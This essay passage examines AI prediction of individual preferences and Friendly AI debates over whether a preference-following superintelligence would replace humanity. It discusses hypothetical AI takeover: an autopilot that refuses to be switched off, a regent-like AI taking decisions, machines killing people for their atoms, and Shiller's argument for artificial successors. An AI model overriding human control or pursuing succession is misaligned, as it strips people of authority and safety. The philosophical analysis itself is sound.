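That figure comes from *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main example is S, a married 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on similar people might show that most young women with her background would want the feeding to stop.

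Earp and colleagues propose to further train a language model on material about S herself, which might include her emails, her medical records and any treatment questionnaires she completed while she was well. The model might predict that S, unlike most such women, would want the feeding to continue. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family to be involved. Nobody had built such a system when they made the proposal.

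Two of its critics, Starke and Jox, have since helped to develop a prototype that uses somewhat different methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prototype's average accuracy was up to 70.6%. At that rate, ten independent predictions would all be right about 3% of the time, compared with about 2% at the accuracy of surrogates in the 2006 review. This small advantage may not be real, because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of situations, and surrogates' accuracy rose by ten percentage points when the situations became easier.

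Some critics think that accurate prediction isn't enough to respect a patient's autonomy, roughly her authority to run her own life. On the strongest version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to John, others should decide for her using only the reasons and evidence she would have used. If S refused tube feeding, her reason would hardly be that most women her age refuse it. O'Neil asks only that a prediction rest on information the patient would accept, or at least not reject, as relevant to her preferences. A model trained on S's writing comes closer to meeting both demands, since the writing may contain her reasons. But John and Sharadin object that a machine can't appreciate reasons at all.

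Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for machines than for people. If S had recently told her husband what she wanted, he could report it without understanding why, and few people would think he had failed to respect her. Many patients can't explain their preferences anyway.

This is convincing when the surrogate reports a decision the patient has already made, but the predictor is for patients who haven't made one. If the only evidence is what S wrote about other subjects, her reasons are the main link between that evidence and her treatment, so it matters more whether the prediction follows those reasons.

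In their later paper, Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could give reasons that families can check. It might cite an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. If the email exists, it is useful evidence regardless of how the model made its prediction. But a model can also give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its prediction, much as participants in Johansson's experiment explained why they had chosen photographs they had rejected.

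Patients may also care how others find out what they want. Mainz points out that a patient might object to a prediction based on her demographic group, and she might also object to one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude particular sources or refuse the predictor altogether. Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that the patient can correct and approve while she is still able to. Once she approves it, the directive is her own decision, which removes most of the objection. A Friendly AI could seldom use this safeguard if Nesov was right that the strategies it must compare are too large for a human to understand.

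### Simulated respondents

Tests of language models have used many more questions than the medical studies. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and used it to predict that person's answers.

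Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports the original survey result as 85%. The model was 85% as accurate at matching people's answers as they were at matching their own two weeks later, so it gave the right answer less than 85% of the time. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their revised paper gives the figures needed to interpret such a percentage. The right-hand column below divides each result by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

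| How the survey answers were predicted | Correct | Relative to participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic information | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The division is reasonable, because nobody can fairly expect a model to match people's answers more consistently than they do themselves. But it produces high scores even for a method that uses no information about the individual, since giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between 59.3% and 79.5% the model covered. With both the interview and the survey answers, it covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or about two thirds, so knowing about the individual helped substantially.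 After the original analysis, but before the revision, three of the authors founded a company that develops such simulations.

Giving the model more information about the players did not improve its predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic information alone. Predicting the average choice for every player would have given an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An AI that learned human preferences mainly from what people say could have the same weakness.

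Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using "digital twins", language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 new studies, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions, on subjects ranging from privacy to hiring by algorithm. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, but the average correlation between their answers and the people's was only 0.197.

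These two results are compatible because they measure different things. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, expressed as a fraction of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether the people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers. An invented example with four people shows how far apart the two can be:

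| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Twins that all answer 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Twins that answer two points too low | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Strictly, a correlation is undefined when all the twins give the same answer, but Peng and colleagues count it as 0. Twins that all answer 5 are accurate because most people are near the middle, but their answers don't show how Ann differs from Dan. The real twins were somewhat like this, varying less than the people did on 154 of the 164 questions or other outcomes. Random answers would have had an accuracy of 0.629, a model with no information about the person had 0.734, and one with only demographic information had 0.746. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they raised the correlation from 0.145 with only demographic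 information to 0.197.

Researchers can also calculate correlations in different ways. The original version of Park's study correlated each person's simulated and real answers across many questions. A model can score well on this measure just by predicting that each person rates friendship above traffic jams, as nearly everyone does. Peng and colleagues correlated simulated and real answers across people, one question at a time, which shows whether the model can predict how people differ.

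Even so, the revised simulations by Park and colleagues do seem to capture more of the individual. With the fullest information, they agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. The newer language model may explain part of the difference, though when Peng and colleagues tried other models, the average correlation never rose above 0.232. The questions probably matter too. Park's model predicted answers to a well-known survey from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues included many new questions that had little to do with the information given to the twins. If prediction does get worse as questions become less familiar, this is a problem for a machine that must rank arrangements of matter unlike anything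 in human experience.

The twins also had biases of their own. Their answers were more favourable to hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A husband who assumes that his wife shares his views makes a similar mistake, but husbands' views differ, so their mistakes partly cancel across a population. Twins built on the same model tend to err in the same direction. A society that used them to find out how much power people wanted to give to machines could get an answer that was too favourable to machines, and asking more twins wouldn't correct it.

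All these studies treat what people said as the correct answer, but Park's participants changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks. Suppose a woman says "no" the first time and "yes" the second, and a model predicts "yes". The prediction is wrong when scored against her first answer and right when scored against her second. Neither score shows which answer, if either, she would give on reflection.

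In medicine it is even harder to check whether a prediction was right. Earp and colleagues (2026) explain that the patient can't confirm the prediction while she is incapacitated, and she may die because of it. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They propose comparing predictions based on earlier data with what patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it.

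Researchers could extend this design to test whether a model can predict the effects of a little reflection. The model would predict what healthy people will say about life on a ventilator after a month of learning about it and talking to patients who use one, and researchers would compare the predictions with what those people actually say. But Nesov's standard is what people would favour after unlimited thought, which no experiment can observe.

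## Why preserving preference is said not to replace people

Suppose an AI could predict perfectly what people would want on reflection. People could still fear that it would replace them, and they might mean any of four things by this:

- It might end their lives. For example, a machine that wants only paperclips might kill everyone for the atoms in their bodies.
- Other minds might succeed them. People might have fewer and fewer children, until conscious machines were living in the empty towns.
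- It might take over their decisions. A town council might still meet every Tuesday, only to find that a machine had already settled everything on the agenda.
- It might substitute another preference for theirs. If a small sect built the machine in secret, everyone else might have to live by the sect's idea of a good life.

Each of these fears can come true without the others. The council members are alive and well, and may be getting the drains and bus routes they would have chosen. The paperclip machine leaves the towns empty, so nobody succeeds the people who lived there. Defenders of Friendly AI usually reply without distinguishing between these fears. They say a Friendly AI could no more take a person's place than the rules of chess could take a player's.

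### The visitor who asked for the university

According to the reply, the critics make what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagines a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organised, and his mistake is to look for it as one more item alongside them. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as a second thing hidden inside the body.

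According to the reply, the AI is more like the arrangement under which the future's inhabitants live than like one more inhabitant who will need room. People who fear replacement are said to be counting it as an inhabitant.

Nesov came closest to saying this in the thread about status. He had complained that other people's talk about Friendly AI was hopelessly anthropomorphic. A commenter answered that people naturally discuss human preferences in human terms, and that they were humanising only the humans whom the AI would serve. Nesov replied that the AI would serve human preference rather than human beings, and that this preference was "an altogether different kind of thing", which people had never experienced. He added that the arrangement of the atoms in a spoon isn't spoon-shaped just because it belongs to a spoon.

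"Category mistake" is a description of this reply, not Nesov's own name for it, and he wasn't answering a charge of replacement at the time. He was explaining why nobody could foresee a Friendly AI's future as a story about people and their experiences. But his remark supplies the distinction the reply needs, which then runs as follows:

1. To replace people is to put something else in the role they fill.
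2. People's role is to be those whose lives the future is about.
3. A Friendly AI is a process that makes the future follow a preference.
4. So a Friendly AI does not fill people's role, and does not replace them.

### Testing the premises

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a process that makes the future follow a preference might also have a life of its own, and the future could then be about that life too. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the AI is nothing more than such a process.

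The first premise is plausible, but a difference in kind doesn't prevent replacement. Cars replaced horses, although a car is not an animal. When a parliament fixes the sentence for a crime, a rule takes over a decision that judges used to make, and a rule is even less like a judge than a car is like a horse. Ryle's visitor was confused because the university doesn't compete with its colleges for anything, whereas cars and horses competed for the same journeys. Whether a Friendly AI would displace people depends on whether it would do something they would otherwise do, whatever kind of thing it is.

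According to the second premise, people are the beneficiaries of the future, but this does not follow from Nesov's remark. If the AI serves human preference rather than humans, it will serve humans only as far as that preference favours them, just as a solicitor will give the family nothing if the will leaves everything to charity. Nesov accepted that human preference might not favour recognisable human beings.

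The argument does not show that people would survive. A paperclip machine is also a process that makes the future follow a preference, though not a human one. By the same reasoning, it doesn't fill people's role, so it doesn't replace them, even if it kills them all. If a Friendly AI would spare people, it would be because human preference presumably includes a strong wish to stay alive and the builders copied that preference correctly.

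Yudkowsky thought people often imagine the wrong kind of danger. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* quotes him mocking films in which a machine announces that humans have had their time and, like the dinosaurs, become obsolete. He believed that the urge to overthrow a chief came from human tribal politics, so a machine would have no reason to share it. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to try to take people's place, but an AI might still exterminate them without that ambition.

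The argument also does not show that the AI would follow people's own preference. A solicitor who inherits nothing can still carry out a forged will, and the rightful heir then loses her house. A Friendly AI might likewise follow a preference that is not people's own, either because it was copied wrongly or because people changed after the copying. Nesov would say that the AI still had the human preference, but the people living under it might feel that someone else's had replaced theirs.

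### Whether a Friendly AI would be a person

The reply that preserving human preferences does not replace people is strongest against the fear that AI will succeed humans. This holds as long as the AI is not a person, because a machine with no life of its own can't live in people's place.

Yudkowsky insisted on this condition in a discussion under his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the geniuses who populate Earth decode a message written in flickering stars and gradually work out that their universe is a simulation on a computer belonging to slow-witted creatures with tentacles. They then trick the creatures and escape into the outside world. The contact takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the people, who stand for an AI much faster and cleverer than its makers.

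A reader called RI asked how moral it would have been if all those generations had instead been required to think and act exactly as the creatures would wish on reflection. Yudkowsky replied that this would of course be immoral, and that "A Friendly AI should not be a person." When another reader, Julian, asked why, Yudkowsky gave four reasons.

Yudkowsky thought that designing a new person with a life worth living was even harder than designing a Friendly AI, and that a machine that isn't a person can't suffer from its designers' mistakes. He also thought that a person has a right to be treated as an end, whereas the Friendly AI project is a means to something else.

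His other reasons concerned humanity. He held that an AI that was a person would have a right to guide its own destiny and try to steer the future. If it were enormously powerful, existing people could have less of a say, which would give them a motive to resist the project. Creating it might also irrevocably pass humanity's role to a successor. "It wouldn't be our universe any more," he wrote, and he didn't think a team of programmers should make that decision alone. He agreed with the critics that a Friendly AI could be humanity's successor if it were a person.

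Yudkowsky (2006) had earlier taken a similar view, writing that a new intelligent species, even one with a single member, would be "a child of humankind" as well as of its programmers. He later added that such a mind might be a trillion times the size of a human one, and that people might conclude on reflection that it mattered more than their whole species. This is a problem for the reply, because if human preference favours helping whoever matters most, an AI that faithfully followed it might decide that the future should be mainly about the AI. Yudkowsky advised beginning with a machine that isn't conscious, because people can make it conscious later but can't undo the creation of a conscious one.

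Julian was not persuaded. He said parents also bring children into lives the children may dislike. He added that few people have a child out of pure duty, so being a means to someone's enjoyment doesn't degrade a person who is also an end. He thought Yudkowsky's concern for humanity's position was mere partiality. If chimpanzees had built an unconscious machine to invent cities for them, so that human beings wouldn't surpass them, an impartial observer might think they had missed an opportunity.

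Yudkowsky answered that biology makes nearly all the choices for parents, while programmers would have to get each one right. Programmers could repair a faulty machine, but a faulty person might refuse the repair. As for the chimpanzees, he was shocked that readers thought he wanted humans to go on "running around on two legs until the end of time". He expected people to grow into more advanced minds themselves. He opposed one team creating such a mind from scratch and so deciding the matter for everybody. This largely answers the charge of partiality, because he objects to who would make the choice and how, without claiming that humans must always be on top.

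Other readers wanted AI to be humanity's successor. One imagined a *Homo erectus* philosopher who refuses to evolve into *Homo sapiens* because it seems too dangerous. This reader argued that an AI should steer its own course because that course would be better than ours. They thought making the AI a mere process would waste a chance to create something better than humanity.

#### Whether anyone could build such a machine

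Some readers doubted that anyone could make a superintelligent machine that wasn't a person. A commenter called Unknown appealed to Yudkowsky's rejection of "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to conscious people but have no consciousness. Unknown argued that any superintelligent AI could say that it knows two and two make four, and that it doesn't know whether the number of stars is odd or even, and that it would therefore also claim to be conscious. If that claim were false, zombies would be possible.

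Another commenter, Z. M. Davis, replied that the argument against zombies applies only to things that are physically the same as conscious beings, or nearly so. A program that works differently might say "I" only because that makes it easier to use, as with Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office. Unknown conceded that an unconscious program might pass for a human in conversation, but not that it could be superintelligent. Davis was right that two things can give the same answers for different reasons. But this shows only that an unconscious superintelligence is conceivable, and Davis admitted having no experimental evidence either way.

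A further difficulty is that the AI would have to represent what people want without wanting it for itself. If its builders copied a woman's wish to be warm too literally, the machine would want to be warm. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a machine that serves human wants must learn to exclude itself from those it serves, and that by then it would closely resemble a human being. Someone replied that a dog's owner can learn what pleases and upsets the dog without being pleased or upset by the same things. The comparison shows that a mind can understand a want without sharing it, but the owner is conscious, so it doesn't show that an unconscious machine could do the same.

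Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "nonperson predicate", a test that would never clear a person, though it might flag some things that aren't persons. Programmers would run only what the test cleared. A test that cleared only pocket calculators would be safe but would also rule out a Friendly AI. A useful test would therefore have to clear a machine with more than human intelligence and a full command of language, and one critic pointed out that people recognise persons partly by these traits. Yudkowsky replied to Julian that programmers would need to know how to tell what isn't a person anyway, to stop the AI from creating conscious people when it simulates them, but this makes the research more urgent without making it easier.

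Personhood may also come in degrees. A commenter on *That Alien Message* objected to the idea that a machine suddenly becomes conscious, arguing that a baby doesn't become self-aware on its second birthday. If he was right, a Friendly AI could be partly a person, and people would have to decide how much its interests count.

A more recent LessWrong post proposes avoiding the problem by giving the AI no interests of its own. Its author thinks people make a "category error" if they assume that a machine they built would want a share of what is available, as an evolved creature would. He argues that an AI that cared only about human welfare would refuse any moral standing and, if people insisted, would ask them to count human interests in place of its own. A commenter objected that a conscious being's suffering matters whatever the being asks for. The objection is sound, because a saint who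 gives away everything can still be in pain. If the AI could suffer, its life would be part of what mattered about the future, even if it never said so.

Even an AI that certainly wasn't a person could bring about succession by creating other minds. A commenter under *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a later post on the same idea, regarded AIs as humanity's cultural successors and wanted to enjoy their company. He therefore expected one of the first projects of an unconscious AI to be creating a conscious successor to itself. He was assuming that human preference, or at least the AI's version of it, would favour this, but he was right that an AI wouldn't have to be conscious to create a mind that was.

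### An executor, an autopilot and a regent

An AI can take over the decisions people make now, even if it is not a person. In the thread under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, someone replying to whpearson wrote that people would like an external agent to carry out what they really want "without further consulting with us". People already let others act for them this way, though they don't always give up a decision by doing so.

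An executor takes no decisions away from the woman whose will he carries out, because the will takes effect only when she dies. If her solicitor sold her house while she was alive and sent the money to the charity she had named, she would be outraged, even though he had followed the will. Humanity is still alive, so the comparison with an executor supports the reply only for times when the people now living will be dead. By then, other people will be living under the preferences of the dead. The common law traditionally limited this kind of control with its rule against perpetuities, which roughly let people tie up property for the lifetimes of those already living plus 21 years.

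An autopilot acts for a pilot who is alive and awake. It keeps the aircraft on its heading, but the pilot chooses the destination and can switch it off, so it takes over some of his work without taking his authority. Suppose the airline installs a version that can predict what he would want on reflection. He misreads a warning light and reaches for the switch. The autopilot correctly predicts that he would regret turning it off, and stays on. The flight is safer, but he has lost his authority over it.

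The other passengers have lost nothing, since they were never flying the plane. A defender of Friendly AI could say that humanity has always been in their position. No one decided that the world should take up farming, and no one is steering the next thousand years, so a machine that did the steering would take that decision from nobody. This is a strong point about the general course of history, but a singleton could also settle questions that people do decide. Parliaments decide whether to go to war, and couples decide whether to have children. A Friendly AI might leave such decisions to them if that is what people would prefer on reflection, but then the defender's argument would depend on what people prefer and no longer on what kind of thing the AI is.

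The closest of these comparisons is a regent who rules by a king's known wishes. When George III became too ill to rule in 1811, his eldest son took over as regent. The prince's political friends were in opposition, but he kept his father's ministers in office, saying he didn't want to hinder the king's recovery. In a sense the prince governed by his father's preference, but his father no longer governed. It would have been absurd to tell the king that his son couldn't have taken over his decisions because a regent is a different kind of thing from a king.

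Parliament gave the queen and a council, not the prince, the task of announcing the king's recovery, which would end the regency. In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, by contrast, the AI itself would judge when people were wise enough for their own votes to count in full. George III never recovered, and when he died in 1820 the regent succeeded him. An AI that wasn't a person couldn't inherit the future as the prince inherited the throne, but it could still rule as he had during the nine years of the regency.

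### A preference without anyone to hold it

A critic can also use Ryle against the reply. *The Concept of Mind* describes another visitor, who is watching cricket for the first time. After learning what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, he asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not an additional job, so it could not be preserved without them. A critic may say that human preference is likewise just a way in which people judge, choose and care about things, so it would also be a category mistake to speak of an AI preserving it apart from them.

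Nesov's spoon example can also support this objection. The arrangement of the spoon's atoms isn't spoon-shaped, but it isn't separate from the spoon either, and melting the spoon destroys the arrangement.

One answer is that people can talk sensibly about things that nobody will ever meet. Ryle himself mentions the average taxpayer, who isn't a real person but whose income a statistician can work out from the incomes of real taxpayers. Talk of human preference could make sense in the same way if someone could explain how to work out that preference from facts about real people. Goetz complained that Yudkowsky had never addressed whether it makes sense to talk about human values, or what "saving the human race" means. Nobody has produced the calculation, so neither the critic nor the idea's defenders have settled whether it is confused.

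Nesov could have answered differently, that a preference always has a holder but the holder need not be human. He wrote under *The problem of pseudofriendliness* that a system's goals lie in what it does, including everything that happens inside it, and that it makes no difference which atoms do it. Someone who had measured the spoon before it melted could make another with the same arrangement. Similarly, an AI could hold the preference that people hold now.

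This rescues the idea of preserving a preference but makes the original reply less convincing. The new spoon is itself a spoon that can stir tea, not merely the arrangement of the old one. If the AI holds human preference as people do, it seems more like another college than like Ryle's university. It needn't be a person, since Nesov credited even mice with preferences, but it would at least share one of the roles that people now fill.

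A defender could avoid this by saying that the AI would only act on people's preference, not have it. A husband can likewise choose the treatment his unconscious wife would have wanted, even if he would choose differently for himself. But he does this because he cares about her or about his duty. A machine might have no such motive, which is why Nesov wanted it to hold human preference itself. This makes it harder to argue that the machine and the people would be entirely different kinds of thing.

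## Whether a future without recognisable humans would still be a replacement

Nesov himself raised the hardest problem for the claim that a Friendly AI would not replace people. In the thread about status, another commenter imagined a Friendly AI making everyone better off without making the world perfect for anybody. He thought most people might still lose contests for status, but that even the losers would much prefer that world to the present one. Nesov objected that nobody could foresee anything so specific. He thought it "quite likely" that a world rebuilt by a Friendly AI would contain "no recognizable humans".

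The commenter asked whether such a machine would still be a Friendly AI, and whether humanity would really want a world like that. Nesov replied that the machine he meant had captured humanity's preference correctly, so it was a Friendly AI by definition. "Status quo has no power," he added. Anyone who expects people to remain therefore needs a reason to think that keeping them is the best use of the available matter, and he wasn't sure that strong enough reasons existed. In his view, people assume that humanity wants a world with humans in it because that is what they are used to. He argued that an AI that worked out the best world from human preference would respect humanity's values but not the accidents of its history.

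Nesov reasonably starts from the point that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter contain people, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best one did, unless human preference specifically favours people. But there is a good deal of evidence that it does. Most of what people care about involves other people, from jokes and hospitality to particular friends. Nesov's own argument about drift relied on preference being very detailed, and much of that detail concerns human life. He could answer that other beings might also have jokes and friends, or that what people say is a poor guide to what they would prefer on reflection. But if that preference is unknown, there is no basis for calling a world without people "quite likely".

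His answer about the name also has a practical drawback. If people could not recognise their own preference, as he believed, they could watch a machine build a world that excluded them and not be able to tell whether it had identified that preference correctly.

### Three ways for people to disappear

Nesov didn't say what would have become of the recognisable humans. Five hundred years from now, a fishing town of a thousand people might have nobody who looks or thinks like a human being. The inhabitants might have altered their bodies and minds gradually. They might have had fewer and fewer children while machines took over the boats and eventually the houses. Or a machine might have killed them all one night and rebuilt the town from the remains.

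People alive today could easily endorse gradual change, and some already hope for it. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists overlook this group when they write about people who want AI to succeed humanity. Many of the Silicon Valley thinkers Torres criticises reject that idea and want to merge with machines or upload their own minds, so that the new beings would be transformed versions of themselves. Torres thinks this would still end the human species. But if people still exist in another form, no one else has replaced them.

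In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI unless they make a special effort. He points out that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could defeat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects enhanced people to fall behind in the same way. A Friendly singleton could protect them from this competition, but only if human preference favoured keeping them.

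People could also choose to die out. If each generation were half the size of the last, a world of eight billion would have about 7,600 people after twenty generations and nobody after thirty-three, roughly a thousand years from now. No one would have to die early. This would be succession even if everyone approved, just as a baker who gladly sells her shop to a stranger has no grounds for complaint but has still been replaced. The approval of people alive now also would not cover later generations. The 7,600 people alive after twenty generations might want large families, and an AI that held them to their ancestors' preference would be overriding them.

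Killing people is much harder to endorse, since nearly everyone wants to live. But Nesov's standard is the preference of humanity, and a combined preference could in principle favour using everybody's atoms for something better, even those of people who refuse. Suppose a townsperson would have agreed to this after unlimited thought. The machine kills him while he begs it not to, although he never became the person who would have agreed. Under Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should listen more readily to "no" than to "yes", the machine would probably have spared him, but Nesov's proposal has no such rule unless it is part of human preference.

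### Changing too much to survive

Gradual change is reassuring only if people survive it. One commenter told Nesov that a person who diverged too much from what he is today would effectively be dead. If so, in a town where everyone had transformed themselves that much, the original inhabitants would have died unnoticed and strangers would be living in their place.

Small changes can add up to a future without recognisable humans. Suppose a man keeps 99% of his traits each year and never regains the ones he loses. He will hardly notice any difference from one year to the next. After a hundred years, he will have about 37% of his original traits, and after five hundred, less than 1%.

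But counting traits doesn't settle whether he has died. A woman of sixty may share few opinions, habits or memories with the child she was at four, yet nobody thinks the child died. It seems to matter that she grew up through her own experiences, with each stage building on the one before. If a surgeon replaced the four-year-old's mind with that of an unrelated woman of sixty, her parents would have lost their daughter, even if the new mind had as much in common with the child's as her own adult mind would have had.

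The roboticist Hans Moravec described a case between these two in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a simulation, and lets the patient check that nothing feels different before it continues. By the end, the skull is empty and the simulation controls a new body. Moravec thought the patient would survive because the pattern of the mind would, but someone who identifies with their living brain will say that the surgeon killed the patient.

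Nesov's proposal depends less on this question than it may seem to. A man's present preference, like the contents of a file on his computer, can remain a definite standard for the future even after he has changed beyond recognition. An AI could therefore keep following that preference, but this wouldn't show that he still exists, because a will can also be followed after its author dies.

Nesov could add that the man's preference covers his own survival. If the man wants to live and would, on reflection, regard uploading as death, a Friendly AI should leave his brain alone. It could still upload his neighbour, who considers uploading a way of surviving. The AI would not need a theory of personal identity that satisfied everyone. This is a good answer for individual cases, but it is less useful if people disagree about whether humanity as a whole has survived.

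### Cohen's claim for what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen reacted very differently to a case like Moravec's. He imagined a man who checks his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen found this "ghastly". Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, are less sure that it is, but they think ideas in his work can support a serious argument against changing human nature. Those ideas also provide the strongest reply to Nesov.

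Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve only by destroying it. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should tell him to go ahead. Cohen's conservative would object, because *David* matters as the particular thing it is, not merely for its beauty. Cohen called this particular value and distinguished it from personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could afford a finer one.

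Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. They have a certain form of value, and "they are us". He didn't want geneticists to remove all of humanity's bad traits, because some of them, perhaps including envy, are part of the whole that people cherish.

Cohen's view contradicts Nesov's remark that an accident of history gives a species no claim to be kept. Pugh and colleagues consider it an advantage of Cohen's view that the accident doesn't matter. If evolution had produced different people, they would have been the ones worth conserving. Similarly, a mother would have loved a different child if she had conceived a month later, but she still won't exchange the one she has.

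The bias has limits, however. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which Cohen declined to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the idea as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, Δ(x) the extra weight it gets for existing, and y the value of its replacement, people should make the exchange only if

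y − x > Δ(x).

If x is worth 100 and Δ(x) is 30, a replacement worth 120 would not be good enough, but one worth 140 would. So a Friendly AI that followed Cohen might still replace people if it could create something good enough.

Bader also objects that the formula can give different verdicts on the same exchange before and after it happens. Beforehand, people would give up 130 to get 120, so the exchange looks bad. But once the replacement exists, it has extra weight too. If this is also 30, its total is 150, and the exchange looks good. The last humans could then be right to dread their successors, while the successors could be right to celebrate. Bader suggests that it would be better to say that existing things have a status others must respect than to give them extra value. This view is more natural, at least for people. A hospital may not kill one patient to make two healthier ones,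 and the reason is hardly that the patient has a little extra value because they already exist.

A status of this kind clearly protects living people, but it is less clear that it protects their unborn descendants against machines that nobody has built yet. Everyone now living will presumably die, and Bader notes that when people can't prevent a thing's loss and can only choose what follows it, the bias may give them no reason to prefer one successor to another. Pugh and colleagues similarly point out that future individuals don't exist yet, so Cohen's argument extends to them only if humanity is itself an existing thing.

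A future without recognisable humans might still be a replacement. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it was, though not exactly as it was. It is still the same college after centuries of new fellows succeeding those who died, and after the addition of electricity and plumbing. Pugh and colleagues contrast these changes with an imaginary glass tower in the main quadrangle, which would spoil the place even if its rooms were excellent. Similarly, people might gain sharper memories and longer lives and still be humanity, but a town full of conscious machines that had never heard of its human inhabitants would be more like the tower.

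Other philosophers have tried to explain the same intuitions without giving special weight to what happens to exist. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that certain features of a thing can themselves be reasons to conserve it, so we need not defend a bias towards the status quo. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to people's attachments to things in their lives and to the pain of breaking those attachments.

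Nesov could accept any of these explanations. If people would still be attached to humankind after unlimited thought, or would still value its history, a Friendly AI should preserve humankind. The status quo would then matter because people prefer it. But Cohen held that particular value doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. If he was right, people could be wrong to let humanity disappear even if they all wanted to, and an AI that perfectly carried out their preference would help them do wrong.

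### The case for successors

Some writers openly want other minds to follow humanity. Moravec thought of future robots as children of human minds, which is where his title comes from. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument. It has four premises:

1. People will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and the appreciation of beauty.
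2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and the decay of old age.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support much better artificial ones.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should arrange their own extinction to make room for them.

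Shiller supports the premise about future generations by comparing it with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even if the victims would not have existed otherwise. He sees no good way to condemn this while denying that people should make a small sacrifice for a much better future.

He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be smaller than the last. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't claim it is a duty. To readers who think imperfections enrich life, he replies that designers could include the right ones. He argues that improving human beings would be harder than starting afresh, and that they would still need farmland. If diversity is valuable, artificial creatures could be more varied than people, and a few small human communities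 could remain.

Shiller admits that critics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises. The weakest is probably the premise that people would lose little. He imagines that the last people could be comfortable, with their artificial offspring for company. But for many people the end of humankind would itself be a great loss, however pleasant the last few decades were. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with prejudice in favour of one's race or sex. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because attachment doesn't have to involve a low opinion of others, just as a father can refuse to exchange his daughter for a cleverer girl without insulting that girl.

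Cohen's argument supplies what Shiller says is hard to find, something of value in people that nobody can replace. But it may protect less than people hope for. Just as conserving *David* requires only one statue, conserving humanity might require only a few thousand people on an island, while machines used the rest of the planet.

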